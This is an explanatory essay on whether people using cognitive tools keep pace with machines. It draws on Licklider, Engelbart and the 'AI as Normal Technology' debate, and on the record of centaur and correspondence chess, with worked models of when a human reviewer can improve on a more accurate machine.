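# Do People Keep Pace with Their Cognitive Tools? The Historical Evidence

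## The claim that tools keep people level with machines

A cognitive tool is a device or program that does part of a person's mental work, such as an abacus, a pocket calculator, satellite navigation, a chess program or an AI chatbot. Such tools increase what their users can get done. From this, some computer scientists argue that people will stay level with machines, however strong the machines become, because people will be using them. They often also conclude that if people with AI can match AI, they can keep judging what AI systems do and can correct or stop the systems.

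There is some historical evidence on this claim. Machines overtook people at arithmetic generations ago and at chess in the late 1990s, and autopilots and satellite navigation have long done work that pilots and drivers used to do in their heads. People kept working alongside these machines, and researchers measured how the people fared. But the claim's supporters have meant different things by it, and what the measurements can show depends on which meaning is being tested.

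### Licklider and Engelbart

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers, at a time when programming a computer for a single problem took days. He based part of his case on an informal record of his own working hours in 1957. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. When he compared six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, he needed several hours to convert the data to a common form, but only a few seconds to see the answer. Licklider wanted the computer to do this preparation. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the computer had no routine. He warned that although each such situation was very improbable,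 their combined probability was "much too large to neglect".

Licklider did not expect this division of labour to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered exclusively human work, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He saw the partnership as an arrangement for the years before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

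He also described some large automated systems of the 1950s in which human operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He did not count this as partnership, and said the operators were "there more to help than to be helped". A person can therefore work in a system for decades without it being an extension of them in any interesting sense.

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) gave a more optimistic account in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. By augmenting intellect he meant increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He sorted the means into artifacts, language, methods and training. He thought the whole system should be improved, meaning a trained person together with their artifacts, language and methods, because nobody handles a complex situation with inborn abilities alone. Someone with all the natural capacities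 of a city dweller but none of the background cannot drive through traffic or request a library book.

From this Engelbart concluded that native intelligence is unlikely to be what limits a person's effectiveness, and that improvements can continue as long as any contributing discipline advances. He saw no reason why the gains could not be comparable to those in personal travel since horses and sailing boats. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that better tools need not make people more capable without them, since modern travellers can cross an ocean in hours with legs no stronger than a medieval pilgrim's.

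Engelbart's example was an architect working at a screen, helped by a computer that he called a "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside site from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect designs the building. The human's contribution is clear because the machine is much better at calculation and can't design at all. The example doesn't address what would happen to the architect if the clerk could design better buildings.

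### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed recent version of the claim is in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, and describes it as transformative, slow to spread, and something people can stay in control of. It bases the claim on a chain of reasoning about human ability.

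Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power matters rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have vastly more power than their distant ancestors but differ only slightly from them in biology. Knowledge, tools and technology account for the gain, so biology does not fix the limits of human ability. They see AI as one more such tool and conclude that there is no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". If AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, they argue, controlling those systems becomes much easier.

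They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, and that the human member of a team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". They attribute this to speed, because chess rewards long, fast sequences of calculation and most real work does not. Where a real task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect machines to outperform people this dramatically at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and they predict that forecasting and persuasion will not be among them. Much of the disagreement is about whether chess is an oddity or simply a task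 that machines mastered early, since its history is much more useful for predicting the future in the second case.

The argument from our ancestors also has a weakness. Nearly all the tools in human history, such as ploughs and telescopes, achieve nothing without a person, so a person with the tool always outperforms the tool alone. But AI can do the task by itself. The long record of technology making people more powerful therefore provides almost no evidence on whether people can keep level with AI. The informative precedents are the few machines that could already do a mental task alone and better than their users: calculators, chess and Go programs, autopilots, and some medical software.

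In a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made the claim more specific. He said that improvements in AI also improve human intelligence, because AI is a tool that people use. He therefore sees a race between AI-augmented humans and AI systems acting alone, and he thinks people can win it. This claim is bolder than the essay's, and better, because it specifies who is competing and so could turn out false. But he expects that policy and politics will be needed to keep AI systems from acting alone in ways that threaten human control, and he allows that staying ahead might become impossible in some distant future.

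He called the goal "co-superintelligence", a word that two Meta researchers had already used for something weaker. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want AI developers to build systems that do research together with people, so that each side improves the other. By co-superintelligence they mean AI helping people gain abilities beyond their present ones. They also expect AI in the long run to surpass humans "in all task metrics, and by a large margin". Both could happen, since people can become far more capable and still fall further behind. The second expectation is harder to reconcile with their hope that humans will always be a necessary part of decision-making. If machines are better at everything, people may still insist on taking part, but they would have to be necessary for some reason other than performance.

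Narayanan's argument about control does not depend on people outpacing machines. In a note about how much of its own work the AI company Anthropic has automated, he argues that a human bottleneck is a good thing. He says people need not check every task, as long as the process as a whole has enough points for human oversight and developers invest in human understanding. He warns that full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI systems build their own successors, could upset this balance.

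The normal technology view depends less on the claim about people and tools than the essay might suggest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis and puts at its core the long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and an effect on society. People can intervene at many points in that chain, and many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay of November 2025 with forecasters who expect much faster change, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful if "strong AGI", a demanding form of artificial general intelligence, is developed and deployed within a decade. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, those forecasters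 reject the idea that superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible. They also deny that control can contain the risk without alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

The current position dates from November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and gave four theses as its worldview. The theses are that advanced AI is a transformative technology; that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace at which it transforms society; that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform; and that defence against AI's risks needs a broad portfolio, with the resilience of society at its centre and alignment as only one part. They expect capabilities to go on improving quickly, but they see a widening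 gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. None of the four theses states that people with tools will match AI, and accepting or rejecting all four would not settle whether they will.

### When the tool counts as part of the mind

One theory in philosophy would settle the question. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the skull. They say that if an object does something everyone would call thinking if it happened in the head, the object is part of the person's thinking. In their best-known example, Inga and Otto want to see an exhibition in New York. Inga remembers the museum's address and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook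 he carries everywhere. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he opened the notebook.

They thought an object had to be more than handy to qualify. Otto's notebook does because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds there. They added, with less confidence, that he had consciously endorsed the information in the past.

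If an AI system counts as part of the person who uses it, every improvement in the system is an improvement in the person. No machine can then pull ahead of its own user, and people keep pace by definition. The problem is that this would be true whatever happened, even if the human half of the pair did nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the same difficulty in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay when they write that people can take other intelligences into their own, though they do not cite Clark and Chalmers at that point.

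Anyone can also match a machine trivially, by copying its answers. A beginner who plays whatever a chess program recommends will play at the program's strength, but nobody would say that the beginner has kept up with chess programs. A real test has to compare a person using the tool with the tool alone. If the person does no better, they have kept pace only by relying on the tool.

Otto's case also raises a problem for oversight. The notebook counts as his memory partly because he does not check it. Someone overseeing an AI system has to treat its output as possibly wrong. So the more smoothly a tool becomes part of its user's thinking, the harder it may be for that user to catch its mistakes.

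### Terms and an example

Unaided skill is how well a person does a task without a tool, and assisted performance is how well they do it with one. Someone who says that a technology makes people more capable may mean either, and one can improve while the other declines. A driver who uses satellite navigation gets to more places with fewer wrong turns, but may over the same years get worse at finding the way without it. Engelbart's system of person, tools and training is about assisted performance, while a teacher who hopes that a chess program will make pupils stronger players is thinking of unaided skill.

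Augmentation means that a person does better with a tool than alone. Synergy means that the person and the tool together do better than either alone. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gets 70 right, and a program reads the same scans and gets 90 right. The doctor then reads them with the program's answers on the screen, free to accept or overrule each one, and gets 82 right. This is augmentation, because the doctor got 12 more right than before, but it is not synergy, because the program alone got eight more right than the two together.

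The pair's score is the program's score, plus the number of program errors the doctor corrects, minus the number of correct answers the doctor wrongly overrules. In the example, the doctor corrected 3 of the program's 10 errors and wrongly overruled 11 correct answers, so the pair scored 90 + 3 − 11 = 82. Had the doctor corrected 6 errors and wrongly overruled 2 correct answers, the pair would have scored 94, which is synergy. The doctor's unaided score is 70 in both cases, so the difference comes from how well the doctor could tell when to trust the program.

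Suppose next that a new version of the program gets 98 right, leaving only two errors to fix. If the doctor fixes both but still spoils two correct answers, the pair scores 98, the same as the program alone.

| | Doctor alone | Program alone | Doctor with program | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules badly | 70 | 90 | 82 | Yes | No |
| Overrules well | 70 | 90 | 94 | Yes | Yes |
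| Overrules well, better program | 70 | 98 | 98 | Yes | No |

Between the last two rows, the doctor's assisted performance rose from 94 to 98 while the doctor's contribution fell to zero. A study that compared only the doctor with and without the program would show a larger benefit than ever. Augmentation alone, however large, therefore cannot show that people are keeping pace.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a tool takes over the work. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Oversight is people's ability to judge what a machine does and to correct or stop it. It does not require a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such a rule usually turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor, and they prefer methods such as auditing and monitoring.

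### Four questions

The claim that people keep pace combines several claims, some of which can be true in practice while others are false. The historical evidence is easier to read with a separate question for each.

The question in Narayanan's race is whether a person adds anything to a machine that is stronger at the task. Answering it requires comparing the results of the person and machine together with those of the machine alone. The comparison has to be repeated as the machine improves, because the person's contribution may disappear.

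Whether people learn from a machine is measured by comparing their unaided skill before and after a period of use. Narayanan does not think this learning happens by itself. He reports spending about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working with AI, and he says that what people can do with AI improves only if they work at it.

Supporters of the claim also worry that people may lose a skill once a machine does the work. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people hand AI the tasks they have not yet mastered and so lose what little ability they had. His remedy is to master a task first and use AI on it afterwards. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, ask for AI systems that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps. They imagine a world in which coding programs had learned to produce finished software directly,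 with no source code that a programmer could read, and they think programmers would have experienced this as replacement. On their view, whether people stay capable depends partly on which tools developers choose to build, and records of existing tools cannot fully show what would happen with tools designed to keep people capable.

Of the four questions, the one most relevant to oversight is whether the person notices when the machine is wrong. Licklider gave people the job of evaluating the computer's contributions and handling the cases it could not, and Narayanan expects human effort to shift from building systems to evaluating them. Both rely on people to catch errors in work they no longer do themselves. Whether they will does not follow from the answers to the other three questions. A patient who could never perform an operation can still tell the surgeon that it is the wrong knee,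 and an expert who could have done the whole task may accept a machine's mistake because it was right every other time that week.

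## Chess teams of humans and engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that could already beat them. From 1998, players entered events in which they could consult an engine (a chess-playing program), and in later events some of their opponents were engines playing without human help. A centaur is a team of a human and one or more engines in which the human makes the final choice of move. Centaurs' results are fairly direct evidence of whether a person adds anything to a stronger machine, at least for the years when some games were still won rather than drawn.

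Chess organisations express playing strength on the Elo scale, on which only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. Equal players expect 0.50 each. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula ignores how a score came about, so a player who wins 20 games and draws 80 does as well as one who wins 60 and loses 40. Engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines, which makes a human's rating and an engine's only roughly comparable.

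### From León to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov came up with Advanced Chess, in which both players use computers during the game. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, with a 333 MHz Pentium II for each player. Juan Molina, a Spanish centaur player who calls himself Ozymandias online, recalls in a short history of the game that the players could consult an engine or a database of old games, but not both (Ozymandias, 2019). The León events ran until 2002 and attracted Anand, Karpov, Kramnik and other elite players. Meanwhile, amateurs played their own tournaments on a free internet server, for no money. The two groups never met, and Anand kept his reputation as the best player of this kind of chess.

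The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight PAL/CSS tournaments between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes. Entrants could use any engines, computers and human helpers, and players called the format freestyle.

A team called ZackS won the 2005 Freestyle Chess Tournament after coming through the qualifier for untitled players. ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) that the team was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. They finished ahead of the giant Hydra chess machines and won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Some spectators suspected that a famous grandmaster was secretly helping the amateurs, and several guessed Kasparov,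 who denied it.

Kasparov later concluded from the result that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The second claim has good support. Without engines, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would be expected to score about three points in a thousand games. The amateurs scored two and a half in the four games of the final, so skill at ordinary chess did not decide it.

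The evidence that process decided the tournament is weaker. One lucky game could have reversed a 2.5 to 1.5 result, and Kasparov already knew the amateurs had won when he judged their process to be better. One tournament is also not enough to compare teams of humans and engines with computers playing alone.

### What the human did

The German publisher Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, helped promote freestyle chess from 2005. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes how a person could usefully intervene. The human managed the clock, decided which lines deserved a deeper search, and chose whether the engine should examine only its best line or several at once. When two engines disagreed, or one engine gave several moves the same value, the human chose the move. Some players also applied their own knowledge of pawn structures, which affect the game over a longer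 span than engines of the time could search.

Centaurs did much of their work before the game, studying their opponents and preparing openings that led to positions an opposing engine handled badly. Nickel reports that in the PAL/CSS years, centaurs outscored engines by more in all-play-all events, where they knew their opponents long in advance, than in open events, where they learned their pairings at short notice.

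In a 2014 game, Erdogan Günes missed a win that he could have found by directing an engine's search. On move 34 he had a winning queen check, but it depended on a rook sacrifice that brought a gain only about ten moves later, and several engines rated the position as a draw. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took about three. When someone entered the check and the obvious replies by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. A player who suspected that the check was strong could therefore have found the win in a minute or so. Günes trusted the engines, exchanged queens and drew. His opponent had seen the winning move on his own screen while Günes was thinking.

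Human help also had drawbacks. Centaurs spent time operating their programs, while an engine playing alone lost no time this way and kept calculating during its opponent's turn. People misread evaluations and entered the wrong moves.

### Did centaurs play better moves than engines?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to answer this by grading the moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013), he used Stockfish 4, an engine released that August, to examine games from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments and from contests between engines. He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines from the same years. His measures included how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish and the player's average error, which is the value lost per move according to Stockfish's evaluations. He calculated average error both with and without an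 adjustment for positions where one side was already ahead.

Freestyle teams did best on move matching, with 8 of the 10 best performances, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100. They did slightly worse than the engines on both forms of average error. Both results can hold because move matching ignores how serious a mistake is, so a team that makes rare but bad mistakes can match more moves and still have a higher average error.

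Regan attributes the engines' low error to one set of games, the test matches of a group called CEGT. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. Because the engines with the smallest errors also had more time, the comparison does not isolate what the human added.

The results may also depend on which engine judges the moves. Regan had used Rybka 3 in an earlier version of the study, and many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, so a high rate of agreement might have shown only that different versions of Rybka choose similar moves. He therefore switched to Stockfish, and the freestyle teams kept their lead in move matching. But Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did. Regan compares this to sampling the particles in a lake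 with a net too coarse to catch most of them, which can still show that one lake has more than another. The method probably ranks large groups of players correctly, but it is less suited to detecting a human's best contributions, because a move that was good for reasons beyond the reach of Stockfish's search would count as an error.

### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, asked whose skill decided the games. They collected data on the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017 and on the same players' ordinary tournament games since 2000, which let them follow 112 players across the three formats. In the engine format, the human selected, tuned and supervised an engine but made no moves.

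| | Ordinary games | Centaur games | Engine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each side's moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Effect of a higher human rating on winning | Large | None detected | None detected |

The players' average rating was just above 1,800, an ordinary club standard, and their engines averaged 3,155. In ordinary chess, a rating one standard deviation higher (183 points) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by about 16. This advantage almost disappeared when engines were used, and in centaur games a higher rating only very slightly reduced losses. Clearly bad moves, the blunders that decide human games, were about a sixth as common in centaur games as in ordinary ones.

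A player's past results in the same format still predicted success. Players whose record was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and 8.4 points less likely to lose an engine game. This ability was unrelated to ordinary chess skill in centaur games and may have been negatively related to it in engine games, though the engine estimate comes from only 84 games. Krakowski and colleagues conclude that engines made the old skill obsolete and created a new one. They found no account of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments, perhaps because players keep their settings secret.

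The study supports the surprising half of Kasparov's maxim with far more games than ZackS played. It compares centaurs only with other centaurs, so it does not show that centaurs beat engines. If a program alone reads 90 scans correctly, one doctor may read 82 correctly with its help and another 86. The second doctor is better at using the program, but both do worse than the program alone. A good centaur player might likewise be someone who replaces few of the engine's moves with worse ones. The new skill may also partly reflect equipment, since a player with a fast computer and a large opening library can use both again at the next tournament.

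### The tournaments of 2014 and 2017

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 came closer to the right comparison. The chess server InfinityChess invited 30 entrants to play each other once for $20,000 in prizes. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. This score of 53.5 to 42.5 corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points.

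That is a modest lead on a small sample. If centaurs and engines were equally strong, 37 decisive games would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They won 20 games with White and only 4 with Black. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so with an equal share of colours they would have scored about 54 per cent overall. Nickel infers that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one.

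The opposing engines differed too. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on very powerful computers, and it scored 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses against centaurs. The centaurs' whole lead therefore came from the other 66 games, most of them against Stockfish. Some of those engines belonged to people who normally played as centaurs but had left a program running because they were busy that evening. Part of the apparent human contribution may have been better hardware or preparation. The even score against Cryptic suggests that an engine with enough of both had caught up with the centaurs.

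Anson Williams's entry, Intagrand, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points out of 29, one point ahead of Maximus (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand was a team of four people, while Alvin Alcala ran Maximus by himself (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014).

Human slips also affected the standings. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed 15 games that were decided by accidents rather than chess, and in five the accident clearly changed the result. One player meant to capture with the queen and dropped it on the neighbouring square. Others entered the wrong move or resigned a playable position, and a few engines malfunctioned. Once Molina allowed for such accidents, the top two led the third-best performer by only 20 to 30 Elo points. At this level of play, entering every move correctly already gave a person an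 edge over some of the field.

By the time of InfinityChess's Ultimate Challenge in 2017, about 89 per cent of games were ending in draws. During the event, Ozymandias published performance tables in a forum thread, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 rounds, an engine entry called Zor led with 11.5 points. Its performance rating was 2600, compared with 2589 for the best centaur with a substantial number of games. These figures are unofficial. Ozymandias left out forfeits and disconnections, and he recorded games decided by a mouse slip as draws unless the win was already clear. He also corrected several of the server's labels for who had played as a centaur.

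Centaurs and engines both finished at the top of the final standings. Soloman, which the tables list as an engine, tied for first, although Ozymandias, in a later thread called *$20,000 ICUC*, ranked its performance only 17th. A centaur called Thomas_A_Anderson came third on a tie-break. So few games were decisive that places depended heavily on who happened to play the weakest entrants. Thomas Zipproth, who built a library of opening moves for engines, observed in the same thread that most wins had come against weak opponents or from mistakes in the stored openings. Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that choosing to be one had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

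### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is now the main place where people with engines compete at length. Players have days to consider each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. The American Jon Edwards won the federation's 32nd world championship and described the experience in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023).

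In earlier finals the best player could win many games. Hans Berliner won the 5th championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two wins, one of them the result of a clerical error.

Edwards could remember when research still beat the engines. In one game, a published opening guide and the engines of the day favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw because the defender could block the dark squares. He played a rook move instead and reached an endgame he could win, though the win was too many moves away for the engines to detect. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move that engines had missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece.

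Edwards says that engines built on neural networks ended this within about two years. He thinks humans' main remaining hope is to manoeuvre slowly behind fixed pawns, following a plan too long for the engine to calculate. He tried this in the world final against Sergey Osipov and spent 37 moves inducing Osipov to advance one pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another approach, and the game was drawn.

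The 34th final began in December 2024. By late August 2026, 54 per cent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Gian-Maria Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026). The remaining games could still produce a winner, since players can agree to a draw early but usually have to play on to win. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws in many other correspondence tournaments at around 98 per cent.

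### What the draws can and cannot show

Players have explained these draws in two ways. Patrik Schoupal, who had been among the leaders in 2014, wrote in the *$20,000 ICUC* thread that engines could now draw a game on their own and that no human could suggest anything they had not already found. Nelson Hernandez, a member of the team that won in 2014, argued in the same thread that if the starting position is a draw, a player wins only when the opponent makes a serious mistake, so two sides that make no such mistakes will draw every game, however much or little the humans contribute.

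If Hernandez is right, chess has a ceiling, and we can calculate how low it has become from the share of games drawn. When a share d of games is drawn, the better side can score at most 1 − d/2 points per game, by winning all the others. The Elo formula converts this maximum into the largest rating lead that results could show.

| Games | Drawn | Highest possible score | Largest visible lead in Elo points |
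|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Krakowski and colleagues | 39% | 80.5% | 246 |
| Centaur, Krakowski and colleagues | 54% | 73% | 173 |
| Engine, Krakowski and colleagues | 77% | 61.5% | 81 |
| Ultimate Challenge 2017 | 89% | 55.5% | 38 |
| Many correspondence events | 98% | 51% | 7 |

If a person's help were worth 100 rating points in games with an ordinary number of draws, it would add at most seven in a correspondence tournament, where draws are much more common. That difference is too small to distinguish from luck over a normal number of games. The absence of wins in correspondence tournaments is therefore almost no evidence that the human contributes nothing.

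Engines can also draw most of their games when no human is choosing the moves. A participant in the *$20,000 ICUC* discussion pointed out that in one championship final in these years, Stockfish beat Houdini by 13 wins to 7, with 80 draws. Krakowski and colleagues found that an engine's rating had no more detectable effect on centaur games than its owner's rating did. Engine strength probably still matters, but the players had mostly chosen engines of similar strength, and good engines make few mistakes for a slightly better one to exploit.

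But the ceiling does not explain everything, because 37 of the 96 games between centaurs and engines in 2014 had a winner, which left plenty of room for human help to show. The centaurs' lead was small, and they had none against the best-equipped engine. Schoupal was probably close to right about 2017, even if that year's results could not prove it. At most, the tournament record supports the conclusion that people added something to engines in the mid-2000s and little by 2014. Drawn games cannot show whether people have added anything since.

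One way to avoid the ceiling is to give the human a weaker engine than the opponent's, which leaves a gap for the human to close. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) describes such a match, played in July 2014. The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky used Rybka 3, a 2008 engine rated about 3050, against Stockfish 5, which was rated 3290 and played alone without a library of openings. Naroditsky lost three games and drew one. With a rating difference of 240 points, Rybka alone would be expected to score about 0.8 points in four games, and the pair scored 0.5. The result gives no sign that Naroditsky improved Rybka's play, though four games are too few to show that he made it worse.

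His notes on the games are more informative than the score. In the first game he blindly followed Rybka's top choice and lost a pawn for nothing, which proved decisive. Later in that game he rejected a correct suggestion because he had lost faith in the program. In the second game he was right to overrule Rybka early on, and he held a solid position for more than 50 moves. Then, tired, he quickly played a losing move that Rybka had briefly rated best. He believed he would never have played it if he had thought about it himself. In the third game he rejected Rybka's correct recommendation and was soon in trouble. He got his one draw by ignoring Rybka's unfavorable evaluations of the opening and aiming for a completely blocked position. Stockfish wrongly evaluated this position as in its favor while it shuffled its pieces for some 50 moves.

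Naroditsky thus got a draw by using knowledge of blocked positions that both engines lacked. But he had trouble telling when to trust Rybka. He was a chess expert with little practice at playing as a centaur, and Krakowski and colleagues' results suggest that these are separate skills. An experienced freestyle player might have done better with the same program.

Correspondence players are trying a new way to separate players who tie under the old scoring. In November 2025, thirteen players, ten of them grandmasters, began a 78-game tournament to test a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. A win scores 5 points to 0, a draw with equal material 2 to 2, and a draw in which one side ends with more material 3 to 1. The trial uses these points only to break ties. Some readers of Nickel's announcement objected that the side with more material doesn't always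 have the better chances, and that players would stop making sacrifices. If the system works, repeated tournaments could show whether the same people keep finishing ahead. But because all thirteen players use engines, the results can identify the best centaur among them without showing whether any of them plays better than an engine alone.

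## When a person improves on a stronger machine

Naroditsky had trouble judging when to trust his own engine, and anyone who can overrule a machine that is usually right faces the same difficulty. A short calculation shows how quickly this judgment gets harder as the machine improves.

### How often a person can afford to be wrong

Suppose a machine answers a question correctly with probability a. A person then looks at each answer and may change it. The person corrects a share r of the machine's wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Counted as in the example of the doctor and the scans, the pair's accuracy is

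a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r.

The machine alone has accuracy a, so the person helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than as. Rearranged, the condition for synergy is

r/s > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the machine gives for each wrong one. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, that number is nine, and the person has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The table shows the break-even point for a person who catches half of the machine's errors. The figures are worked examples, not measurements of real people.

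| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 answers | Errors the person corrects | Right answers the person can spoil before the benefit is gone | The same as a share of right answers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.05% |

Each time the machine's error rate falls by a factor of ten, the person has to change its right answers to wrong ones about a tenth as often to break even. The possible benefit also shrinks, from ten percentage points of added accuracy for a perfect reviewer in the top row to a tenth of a point in the bottom row.

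Two things can make the condition much easier to meet. One is that some errors may do more harm than others. If missing a machine's error does 100 times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, a person working with the 99.9 per cent machine can spoil about 5 per cent of its right answers and still do more good than harm. Someone guarding against disasters may be in this position, since preventing one catastrophe can justify a hundred needless interruptions.

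The person may also know where the machine is weak. Suppose the machine is right 99 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time on a small group of cases that people can recognise. A person who reviews only that group needs a ratio of r to s above 1.5 to improve the results, instead of above 99. So a person who is much worse than the machine on average can still improve its results if they can tell which cases to review.

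### Simulated centaurs

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) tested how hard it is to find such cases in chess, using teams made up entirely of programs. One partner was Maia, a neural network trained on human games to play like people at about 1900 Elo. The other was Leela, a network that learned chess only by playing against itself. Neither searched ahead. When Maia and Leela chose the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a "manager" picked one of their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, playing each of 500 openings once with each colour.

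In the first experiment the partners were almost equally strong, with Maia slightly ahead. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared three kinds of manager:

- The expert was another version of Stockfish, which evaluated both moves and chose the one it rated higher.
- The trained manager was a network that had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in which positions. It saw the board but not the proposed moves, and nobody had taught it the rules of chess.
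- The oracle tried out both moves against a copy of the actual opponent and chose the one that led to the better result. No manager could do this in a real game.

The table gives each team's average score per game. The last column converts the scores into Elo points with the formula for expected scores.

| Player or manager | Score per game | Approximate Elo difference from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
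| Leela alone | 0.35 | −35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 | 0 |
| Expert, least search | 0.48 | +55 |
| Expert, best result | 0.50 | +70 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 | +100 |
| Oracle | 0.80 | +310 |

All three managers achieved synergy, but the expert's knowledge of chess helped less than expected. At its deepest search, the expert would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but it scored only about 0.50 as a manager. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it suffered from the "curse of knowledge", judging each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Maia and Leela had to play on instead, and a brilliant move was a bad choice if they wouldn't find the follow-up.

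They then kept Maia as it was and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. This is the case that matters for people and machines, because Maia, the human-like partner, was now the weaker one. When the gap in strength was smallest, the expert and the trained manager still did better than Leela alone. At the two larger gaps, neither did. The oracle still produced substantial gains in even the most unequal team, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker partner's useful contributions occurred at a few decisive moments, which the practical managers could not identify.

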